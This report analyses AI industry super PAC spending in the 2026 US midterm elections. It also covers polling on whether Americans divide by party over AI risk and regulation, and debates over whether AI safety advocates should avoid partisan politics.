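| Main known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
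| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Each side says the other started it. Brad Carson of Public First called Leading the Future "the forcing function". Adam Kovacevich, who runs a left-of-centre technology trade group, thinks Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws.

Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026. According to Scripps News figures, the company had given about twice that much before the election. Sledge reports that Anthropic did not allow its money to be spent on elections. This condition probably matters less than it seems, because a large gift for lobbying lets a nonprofit save its other donations for campaigns. Public First Action's other donations included millions of dollars from people whose names are not public.

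### The Bores race

In October 2025 Alex Bores, a state legislator, entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. He had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future made him its first target.

Its early advertising argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. The attacks then moved to subjects that upset Democrats more. Bores had once worked for Palantir, a data company with contracts from the federal immigration agency ICE, and Think Big sent messages accusing him of hypocrisy over immigration raids. Bores said he had left Palantir because of that work, and pointed out that one of its founders, Joe Lonsdale, was a donor to Leading the Future. Later advertisements, four years after the Flynn campaign, used the same donor, Bankman-Fried, against Bores. Bankman-Fried's super PAC had spent $100,000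 on Bores's first race for the state legislature in 2022, and one advertisement asked whether this was who should shape "AI safety for our kids", according to the Los Angeles Times (2026).

Public First responded by spending about $15 million to support Bores, roughly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen, spent another $3.3 million to support him, and Dream NYC, whose biggest backers were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee, spent at least $1.7 million.

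These additions explain most of the differences between published totals for the race. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), updated three weeks after the vote, counted more than $23 million from groups linked to the two companies, and $29 million including other technology groups. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put total support for Bores at $19 million and opposition at $8 million.

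On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by about 35% to 39%. Leading the Future could claim to have defeated its main target. But Lasher had co-sponsored the same safety law and wanted a moratorium on building data centres, so the winner also supported regulation. Nadler and the governor had endorsed Lasher, and a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. He might well have won even if neither AI network had taken part.

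The attacks may have helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. But Calvin was on Bores's side, and little-known candidates usually gain support during a campaign. Still, being the industry's chief enemy gave Bores a story to tell in a crowded field and attracted the $15 million.

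In his victory speech, Lasher rejected both networks, telling the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. This was awkward for Public First, which had presented itself as the answer to industry money. Lasher agreed with much of its policy but still treated it as an AI company trying to buy a seat.

The spending was also aimed at politicians elsewhere. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal, with Leading the Future wanting legislators to expect an attack if they regulated AI without consulting the industry, and Public First wanting them to expect help. After the Manhattan race, legislators had evidence of both, and had also seen that an attack might make them famous.

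### How much the networks spent

Published totals for the whole cycle range from $37 million to well over $100 million, mainly because they cover different dates and groups. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a tracker run by the researcher Molly White, while NDTV Profit relies partly on the networks' own accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What the total covers | Spent | Source |
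|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 23 June | The two networks | Over $37 million | Los Angeles Times |
| 26 June | All AI-related super PACs | Over $50 million | Rogelberg |
| 14 July | AI-focused super PACs, races for Congress | $43.3 million | WYSU |
| 29 October | The two networks, primaries only | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| 5 November | All AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million | Stan |
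| After the election | The two networks, all midterm spending | At least $117 million | NDTV Profit |

The July figure is lower than the one for late June because the trackers counted different groups as AI groups. The last row adds $54 million for Leading the Future to $63 million for Public First. This total is probably so much larger than the others because it includes races for state office and other work that a tracker of congressional elections leaves out. For example, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. Figures from federal filings are better for comparing the two networks in races for Congress.

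Fundraising totals have a similar problem. Leading the Future and its affiliates said they raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026), but they entered 2026 with $70 million in hand. The main committee's filing showed only about $50 million in donations. The $125 million total covers affiliated nonprofits and may include pledges.

After the Bores race, both networks spent much less. By 26 October, Leading the Future had put $7.4 million into the general election and Public First had put in $1.1 million. Sledge calculated that contested general-election races had received only 5% of the networks' direct spending. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million unspent at the end of the cycle.

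Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future said instead that money has more effect in primaries, where many voters have never heard of the candidates. That is true, and the super PAC had planned to concentrate on primaries from the start. But its donors were nervous. Greg Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said he would not give again. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

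### Counting winners

According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future supported 48 candidates for Congress and 41 of them (85%) won, with two races still undecided at the time of the count. Public First supported 17, and 10 of them (59%) won.

This comparison reveals little, because a network can raise its overall win rate by supporting candidates who are certain to win. Suppose one network supports 40 certain winners and 8 candidates in close races, and only 1 of those 8 wins. Its record is 41 out of 48. Another network supports 5 certain winners and 12 candidates in close races, and 5 of those 12 win. Its record is 10 out of 17. The first network has the better overall record, but it won only 13% of its close races, while the second won 42%. The real split could be quite different, but the totals alone are not enough to rule this one out.

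Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half its money went to losing campaigns.

Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Its largest bet on a close race was the $4.8 million that groups linked to it spent on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, where Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First had failures too, including the $960,000 it spent on Rhett Marques, who won his Republican primary in Alabama but lost in November, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

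A seat that is safe in the general election may still have a contested primary. Fox News reported that Leading the Future chose several reliably Republican districts because outside money could decide their primaries. In Montana, the group spent $877,000 on Aaron Flint, who beat his nearest Republican rival by 30 points. The rival said the money had "crushed" him, but Flint also had Trump's endorsement. Flint then lost the general election, although the district was supposed to be safe.

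Bores's defeat also affects the two groups' success rates differently. It presumably counts as a failure for Public First, which supported him, but it does not count as a win for Leading the Future, which backed no candidate in that race.

Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee that they will vote as the donors want. Many of the winners Leading the Future backed had little record on AI. Byron Donalds, whom it helped become governor of Florida, publicly supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

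The networks also need different things from Congress. A group that wants to stop or weaken a bill can achieve a lot through friendly access to many members, which it may get by making small donations to likely winners. A group that wants to pass a bill needs legislators who will write it and spend months defending it. Public First did well by that standard on election night, helping to elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, both architects of major state AI laws. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, thought legislators would now fear voters more than pro-AI spending.

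### What the advertisements said

The networks' advertisements usually contained no information about AI. In Utah, a group connected to Public First told Republicans, quoting Trump, that Representative Celeste Maloy "will never let you down". In Texas, Leading the Future called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. In Oregon, advertisements funded by AI money praised a Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Leading the Future had copied this approach from Fairshake, which campaigned on whatever voters already cared about and avoided mentioning its own industry.

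The advertisements left out AI, so voters could not take a party cue about it from them. In that respect, this omission kept AI from becoming a mark of party identity. But the networks were paying for ordinary partisan messages tailored to each party, which did nothing to help people understand the choice between federal and state rules or what a safety test involves. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* observed that no campaign was making an optimistic case for technology, so voters heard little from the side that thought AI would benefit them.

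The Manhattan race was the main exception. Public First's advertisement said that Bores, as a computer engineer, "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and wrote a law to hold big technology companies accountable. In Kansas, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future bought an advertisement that promoted AI but warned that politicians like Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". The group spent only $81,000 there and its candidate lost, but it openly tried to make regulation sound like a left-wing project.

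Candidates talked about AI mostly in terms of things voters could see. Sherrod Brown, who won back a Senate seat in Ohio despite $64 million of cryptocurrency spending, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centres central to their campaigns. On election day, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. Extinction came up much less. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned it in his victory speech to attack "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own product could kill everyone.

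The money itself had become an issue. Bores, Lasher and Utah's Doug Fiefia all told voters that billionaires were trying to buy a seat, which was an easy story to follow. Fiefia, a Republican, won his race for the state senate in June while denouncing AI super PACs. The story gave people a reason to support regulation even if they had no view about how dangerous AI is. It also encouraged them to judge a proposal by who had paid its supporters, which is a poor test when AI companies are paying both sides.

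### Did regulation become a Democratic cause?

Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argued in March that Trump's order against state AI laws had already clarified where each party's factions stood. Several results support this. Dozens of Democrats won after running against the technology industry, and the two best-known legislators to enter Congress after writing state safety laws are both Democrats. Public First tried hard to be bipartisan, but several Republicans it funded lost while its Democrats did better, as UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reported.

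However, 2026 was a bad year for Republicans of every kind. CBS News (2026) found that the election was mainly a judgement on Trump, and that the economy was the largest grievance. Yglesias (2026) notes in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that the country voted a little over four points more Democratic than public polls had suggested. A shift of that size would defeat many Republicans in close races whatever their views on AI. Nobody has yet published a comparison of Brown and Hinojosa with similar Democrats who ignored data centres, which would be needed to tell whether the issue won them votes.

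Exit polls also show less division than the results do. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good, which must include many Republicans. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most opponents of a local data centre voted Democratic, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted for their party. In June, Rogelberg cited a Blue Rose Research survey that ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other. More voters were thinking about AI by November, after a summer of hacks and local building disputes, but an exit poll question about data centres cannot show how many wanted safety tests for advanced models.

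The networks also crossed party lines in choosing whom to support. Leading the Future supported Democrats such as Jared Moskowitz of Florida and Jimmy Panetta of California. Public First helped Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina survive a challenge from a more progressive Democrat. It also spent money on Republicans such as Maloy, who has proposed a law on AI and nuclear risks.

The election tied hostility to the technology industry, and to a lesser extent AI safety law, more closely to the Democrats, mostly by changing which politicians hold office. Republicans can still respond in different ways. Miller and colleagues quote Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, as saying that her party's promise to beat China in AI "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. Carson expects voters in 2028 to demand that both parties be critical of technology companies. Donalds had already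 become more critical of them in Florida, with financial support from Leading the Future.

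## Are voters divided by party over AI risk?

Whether voters divide by party over AI risk depends heavily on what pollsters ask. In 2026 most Democrats and most Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. But the parties had reversed positions on whether to trust the technology. Three-quarters of Democrats thought it was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. These results are easier to reconcile if one separates general worry, support for rules, trust in the government to make them, opinions of AI companies, and belief that AI could end humanity.

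### General worry

The longest series is in Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026). Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. These are the shares who said they were more concerned than excited, with independents counted under the party they lean towards:

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | More worried party |
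|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | Republicans, by 14 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | Republicans, by 13 |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | Republicans, by 9 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | Level |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | Democrats, by 7 |

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) describes the June survey of 5,023 adults that produced the 2025 figures. Worry rose by about 15 points in both parties between 2021 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. After 2023 it rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans, and in 2026 Democrats were the more worried party for the first time.

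Most of the later change came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. The share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It hardly changed in the rest of each party. People with strong political views tend to follow politics closely, so this is roughly what one would expect if signals from politicians were starting to influence voters. However, concern among Republicans had already fallen by 4 points in 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, so Donald Trump's return to office cannot explain the whole decline.

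The question of whether people are more concerned than excited about AI is too broad for the answers to show much about their views on existential risk. Someone who hates dealing with a company's chatbot and someone who expects AI to kill everyone would both say they were more concerned.

Concern about jobs explains part of the change. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to leave fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By June 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats did. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults in which 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about AI taking jobs in their household.

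Democrats include more graduates, so this gap might come from the kind of work people do. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found that education and occupation explained why the parties differed in how much they used AI, but not why they differed in how likely people thought they were to lose their jobs. The parties gave similar answers about job loss through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 points had opened by early 2026.

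The partisan gap was much wider on a question about the pace of AI development. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats said too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Trump had by then opposed slowing down, so the question may partly have measured support for him, though this is hard to determine from a single poll.

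### Support for rules

Several polls have covered AI regulation. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reported a national survey from April 2025. *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (RCR Wireless News, 2025) covered a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults from summer 2025. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center) drew on interviews with 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) described a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters from May 2026.

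Two polls are more recent but less dependable. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults recruited from an online panel rather than sampled at random. *Trump and AI*, a one-page summary, reports a mid-September online poll of 1,007 likely voters but doesn't name the pollster.

| What people agreed with | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Poll |
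|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | Feb–Mar 2026 | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| The government should strictly regulate AI | Apr 2025 | 66% | 54% | Eichen and colleagues |
| AI needs strict regulation because of its risks | July 2026 | 62% | 57% | Rutgers |
| Safety should come before innovation | Sept 2026 | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |
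| Protecting the public should come before innovation | May 2026 | 83% | 77% | Balara |
| The government should certify AI systems | Aug 2025 | 81% | 84% | RCR Wireless News |
| The government should be able to audit AI already in use | Aug 2025 | 78% | 82% | RCR Wireless News |

The gap between the parties is widest, at 24 points, on the question that asks people to judge the current government. Democrats who dislike Trump have a reason to say his government has done too little, whatever they think of AI. The gap is between 5 and 12 points on questions about what the government should do. Republicans were slightly more supportive than Democrats of the two specific powers in the Maryland survey. The wording of the questions probably explains much of this variation, but the polls also differ in date and method.

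Eichen and colleagues found a 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on regulation. They write that the two groups are "of one mind" because party made no significant difference after they adjusted for other traits, but this overstates the agreement. One of those traits was ideology, and liberal views and Democratic loyalty are so closely linked in America that adjusting for one removes much of the other.

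People can also support a rule in a survey without giving anything up. The Maryland researchers found that between 59% and 69% of people agreed with arguments against regulation, such as that it might stifle innovation, while between 77% and 84% agreed with arguments for preventing harm in advance. Many people evidently agreed with both. In a dispute over a bill, a party leader could appeal to either set of arguments.

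The most important disagreement for existential risk may be over working with other countries. In the Fox News poll, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI rules, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. Overall, voters split 51% to 49%. People who fear extinction often want an international agreement because a country that slows down alone may fall behind. Americans began to divide over climate change around the time of an international treaty, the Kyoto Protocol.

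Politicians may have divided by party before voters did. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) used surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023, when Republican voters were still the more worried group. Republican officials were already less supportive of government regulation of AI in general, and of rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. Guber found that politicians also divided before voters in environmental politics.

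### Trust in the government

Whether people trust the government to regulate AI depends heavily on who is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares a survey from February 2026 with one from 2024, when Biden was in office. These are the shares with little or no confidence:

| | Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% |
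| | 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% |

In two years, Republicans went from 16 points more doubtful than Democrats to 13 points less doubtful. Similarly, a CBS News poll found that most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately, while Republicans were divided.

Democrats still appear to have faith in regulation itself, since most of them trust the European Union to regulate AI effectively. In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the EU to do this and 36% trusted the United States, according to Anderson and Bishop. Republicans had the opposite preference, with 54% trusting the United States and a third trusting the EU.

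Republicans support Trump much less firmly on AI than in general. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of them approved of his overall performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were not sure. Among Democrats, 4% approved of his AI policy. About a quarter of Republicans thought Trump put safety first and 42% thought he put innovation first, although 73% of them wanted safety to come first. Many Republican voters therefore either did not know Trump's position or did not share it.

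Neither party has become the obvious choice on AI. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 51% of registered voters said the Democrats would handle it better and 46% said the Republicans would, a gap within the margin of error. When an AP-NORC poll let people reject both parties, about 4 in 10 did. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better equipped. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in early March, a third called both parties inadequate on AI and another 24% saw little difference between them.

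The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have done better than him in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. The 65-point gap was large, though it was the smallest of the eight. It suggests that people who have hardly thought about an issue will favour their own party's politician when a pollster names one.

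### Opinions of the companies

In Pew's figures on companies, the partisan gap grew from almost nothing in 2024 to 12 points in 2026. The Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of well-known companies, found a similar change. According to The Washington Times (2026), OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also grew in the same direction, while Anthropic's gap was only 1 point.

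The most likely explanation is that supporters took cues from their leaders. Trump had embraced most of the AI industry, but earlier in 2026 he ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let anyone use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic was also the AI company without a clear Republican following.

This is suggestive, but the poll first included Anthropic in 2026, so there is no earlier score to show whether Trump's order changed anything. Democrats may also have reacted to what the companies did, such as lobbying against state laws, rather than to anything a politician said.

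Confidence in AI changed in the same way. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By summer 2026, it was 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, according to Rutgers, while the overall figure stayed at about 46%. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which measured opinion daily, found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support around the November 2024 election. The researchers suggested that people may see more to gain from a technology when their own party is about to take power, but they also mentioned Elon Musk's growing association with AI and the technology's commercial success. They warned that AI might become a partisan issue, as climate science has.

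Few Republicans trust AI companies on safety. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reported a December 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters for the campaign group Demand Progress. Only 18% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats trusted AI companies to give safety enough priority. An advocacy group's poll warrants some caution, but a slanted question could hardly account for all of this lack of trust.

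### Belief that AI could end humanity

Pollsters have asked about extinction less consistently than about anything else, and their wording greatly affects the results. In May 2023, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* reported that 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation. In April 2025, 56% told Eichen and colleagues that it would threaten the future of humanity. But Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reported that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June 2026 called extinction itself likely. A person can believe that AI threatens humanity and still expect humanity to survive.

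The survey by Eichen and colleagues is the only one of the three with published figures by party. In it, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten humanity's future. In a poll of about 1,000 people, a 7-point gap could easily be due to chance. The survey also predates the hacking incidents and resignations of summer 2026, when politicians began to talk about extinction much more.

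More recent questions about losing control of AI give some indirect evidence. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that 67% of Americans expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people could not control. In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, about 8 in 10 adults, including most people in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with China, and less about limiting environmental harm. Republicans who believe AI is dangerous could therefore still come to oppose a safety law because it might help China.

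Jain's poll also helps explain why belief in extinction has not yet divided people much. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and about 2% both named AI and thought extinction was likely. Most of those who named AI were apparently worried about something other than extinction. Another quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI that highly. Politicians had little to gain from taking sides on extinction while so few people would vote based on it.

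### Evidence from other countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of regulatory schemes. On average, people chose schemes that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than schemes that put innovation first. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It was weaker in India, and in China it could have been due to chance.

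Countries differed more on who should make the rules. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments to technology companies, while Brazilians slightly preferred the companies. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom wanted international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference.

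Perceived risk predicted these choices much better than left-right ideology did. It also predicted overall support for regulation, while ideology made no significant difference. The researchers had expected people on the left to favour government rules over self-regulation, a traditional left-right issue, but found only a modest difference.

There are two reasons not to conclude that American parties are irrelevant. First, the researchers measured ideology rather than party support, by asking about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. Second, they compared left with right across all seven countries together, and Americans made up only 14% of the sample, so a division in the United States could disappear in the average. The overall result of the Fox News poll hid a division in the same way, because the two parties' voters disagreed about international coordination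 but the total was a 51–49 split.

Perceived risk may also depend on politics. Suppose a Democrat hears her party's leaders warn about AI, decides that it is dangerous and then supports regulation. Researchers who adjust for perceived risk would attribute her support to that perception, even though both began with her party.

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey study of Germany and the United States, found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than other people to favour four kinds of limits on what AI systems produce, including limits meant to improve safety and reduce bias. The researchers thought this was consistent with people following their party's leaders. It is equally consistent with people choosing a party that already shares their views, and a survey taken once cannot distinguish the two.

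### Experiments with party labels

The best way to test whether party cues affect opinion on AI would be to show people the same proposal attributed to different parties, as Cohen did with welfare. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI policy, though several studies come close.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested political messages that were not attributed to any party. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and showed some of them a statement by an invented politician. One version promised new jobs and support for AI, another warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and a third combined the two. The pessimistic statement raised by 6.7 percentage points the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene, and the optimistic one lowered it by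 2.6 points.

The statements brought people's views closer together. Those who had been hopeful about the technology responded more to the pessimistic message, and those who had been gloomy responded more to the optimistic one. Reading either the optimistic or the mixed statement also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues suggest that these results help explain why parties had avoided the subject, since parties usually look for issues that divide voters and motivate supporters. But real politicians have parties, and the experiment left out party affiliation, which might have made people resist the message.

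In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), participants read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates, and researchers asked them whether governments should immediately stop the development of powerful AI systems. This tests whether people excuse bad behaviour by their own party, but not whether they would support a law because their party proposed it.

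A poll from the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* measured agreement with quotations from well-known people. Pope Leo XIV ranked first, with 60% agreeing that AI's builders should "cultivate moral discernment", followed by the Republican senator Josh Hawley. The investor Marc Andreessen ranked last. But each person said something different, so the ranking cannot show how much a speaker's name affects agreement.

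Heavy spending on AI politics might weaken the parties' influence on what voters think about AI. In *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison ran three survey experiments on other subjects and found that people followed their party much less when they also learned that lobbyists and donors had shaped its position. By November 2026, candidates in both parties were telling voters that lobbyists and donors were shaping positions on AI.

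Trump's change of position makes a proper test fairly easy to design. Researchers could truthfully tell some Republicans that he dismissed guardrails in September 2026 and others that he signed the accord on safety auditors two weeks later, then ask both groups about mandatory audits. Barber and Pope used his earlier changes of position in much the same way.

### What would count as polarisation

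A single poll with a party gap is weak evidence of polarisation, because the gap may come from the wording or from people's opinion of the president. A convincing case would meet four conditions:

- The gap widens over several years on the same question.
- It concerns AI or a specific rule, and survives a change of president.
- It is wide enough that most Democrats and most Republicans want different things.
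- It is widest among people who follow politics closely.

General worry partly meets the first condition, since the parties have moved steadily relative to each other since 2023, although they have been moving apart only since 2025. It may meet the fourth, if people at the ideological ends are also the ones who follow politics most. It fails the third, because the gap between 56% and 49% is only 7 points, compared with 54 points on whether the effects of global warming have begun.

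Trust in the government has changed a great deal, but so far the changes seem to reflect what people think of whoever is in office. Support for strict regulation does not meet the third condition, since majorities of both parties want it. Support for international coordination does meet it, but only in one poll. By this standard, Americans are not yet polarised over AI risk.

The speed of the change is more worrying than its size. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats worried about AI rose 20 points relative to the share of Republicans in three years. The share of Democrats who said global warming had begun rose 36 points relative to the share of Republicans in the ten years after 1998, about half as fast. If worry about AI kept shifting at its recent rate, the gap between the parties would reach about 34 points by 2030. But there is no strong reason to expect that rate to continue, and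 much of the shift so far has only brought Democrats level with Republicans.

The second condition will be hard to judge until another president takes office in January 2029. If that president is a Democrat and Republicans become the more distrustful party again, the reversal since 2024 was mostly a reaction to Trump. If Democrats remain more worried about AI itself even when their own party controls the regulators, the division will be much harder to undo.

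## Should advocates stay out of party politics?

Most voters in both parties still want strict rules for AI, so advocates of AI safety laws could lose support if the parties divide over the issue. They disagree about how to prevent that, and a few doubt that they should try. Some would avoid speaking publicly about any other cause. Others would recruit allies in each party, work on bills that get little attention, or join populists of the left and right against the AI companies. A few would openly support one party.

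### Keeping to one cause

The 2026 essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues that leading figures in AI safety make their warnings less convincing when they post about housing, foreign affairs and campus culture. It opens with the example of an astronomer who discovers an asteroid that has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She warns the public on television and testifies before Congress, but between appearances she posts constantly about zoning reform. Even people who agree with her about zoning might wonder how dangerous the asteroid can be if she has time to post about other things.

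The essay does not ask advocates to avoid politics. Licences, treaties and limits on computing power are all political, and it calls these "load-bearing" because the cause depends on them. Everything else is "hobby politics". An advocate who gives her opinion on immigration puts off some of the people who disagree with her, and because outsiders see AI safety as one movement, her colleagues lose credibility too. The essay proposes three rules:

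- Organisations should take no position on anything but AI safety, and endorse no candidates except perhaps on that ground.
- The more public a person's role in AI safety, the more they should keep their other causes to themselves.
- The movement should deliberately cultivate champions on the left and the right, because a universal message about human survival will not protect it.

A reader of another essay, *EAs shouldn't talk about most politics*, gave an economic reason for similar advice. Popular political issues already get so much attention that one more person speaking about them adds little, but that person can do real damage to a neglected cause by associating it with somebody's political enemies.

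However, it is often hard to say which issues belong to the cause. Suppose a president dismisses the officials who test AI models as part of a much larger purge of the civil service. An advocate can hardly defend the testers without criticising the purge. Some people in AI safety also think that society's inability to coordinate lies behind most of the problems they post about, so they do not accept that these are separate issues. The essay's author told critics that every unrelated opinion drives away potential supporters and brings the cause no real benefit. That is a good reason to avoid discussing zoning, but it does not help when the unrelated issue is as hard to separate from AI safety as the purge is.

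Silence may also have long-term drawbacks. One reader who commented on *EAs shouldn't talk about most politics* worried that it would mean giving up a better outcome, in which people see effective altruists as politically diverse and skilled at dealing with both sides. Restraint also offers limited protection against a determined opponent. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores over a former employer and an old donor, and he could not have prevented either attack by posting less.

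### Champions in both parties

Advocates who stick to a single issue give people fewer reasons to distrust their cause, but this does not give any politician a reason to support it. Shared statements help a little more. The 2023 statement on extinction risk showed that rival companies could agree on the danger, but signing it did not commit anyone to supporting a law. Advocates therefore also look for politicians who will argue for safety in their own party's terms.

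AE Studio, a software company that also does research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), tried this with Republicans before the 2024 election. Its *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024) appeared just after Trump won. The company's survey of effective altruists and alignment researchers had found that fewer than 2% called themselves conservative, which meant that few people in the field could speak to Republicans as fellow conservatives.

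AE Studio argued to Republicans that preventing AI from destroying or disempowering humanity is conservative in the most basic sense, because it preserves what earlier generations built. It also argued that America would gain nothing by beating China to a system it could not control, and that safety need not slow anyone down, because alignment research may also make AI systems more useful.

Before asking for anything, the company's staff explained how little researchers understand about what happens inside a model, and how models improve as developers make them larger. They reported that lawmakers and their aides then began to suggest measures themselves, such as more money for the government's AI safety institute. They also advised against sending people who only pretended to be conservative. Leicht, in his newsletter *Threading the Needle*, has also warned that obvious opportunism can hurt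 AI policy on both sides.

This is AE Studio's account of its own meetings, and the company acknowledged that it was asking the government to fund the kind of research it does. It also expected Trump to be sympathetic because he had called advanced AI frightening. Two years later he dismissed the need for guardrails and then signed a voluntary accord on them.

The main weakness of the conservative case is its promise that safety will not slow AI down. AE Studio expected Republicans to reject any safety method that made American systems noticeably less capable, and hoped that researchers would find methods that made them more capable. If researchers find no such methods, the argument about China becomes an argument against safety rules. One reader illustrated this with a dialogue about the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to turn loses. In the dialogue,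 better steering does not make the game safe, because each driver will use it to turn later.

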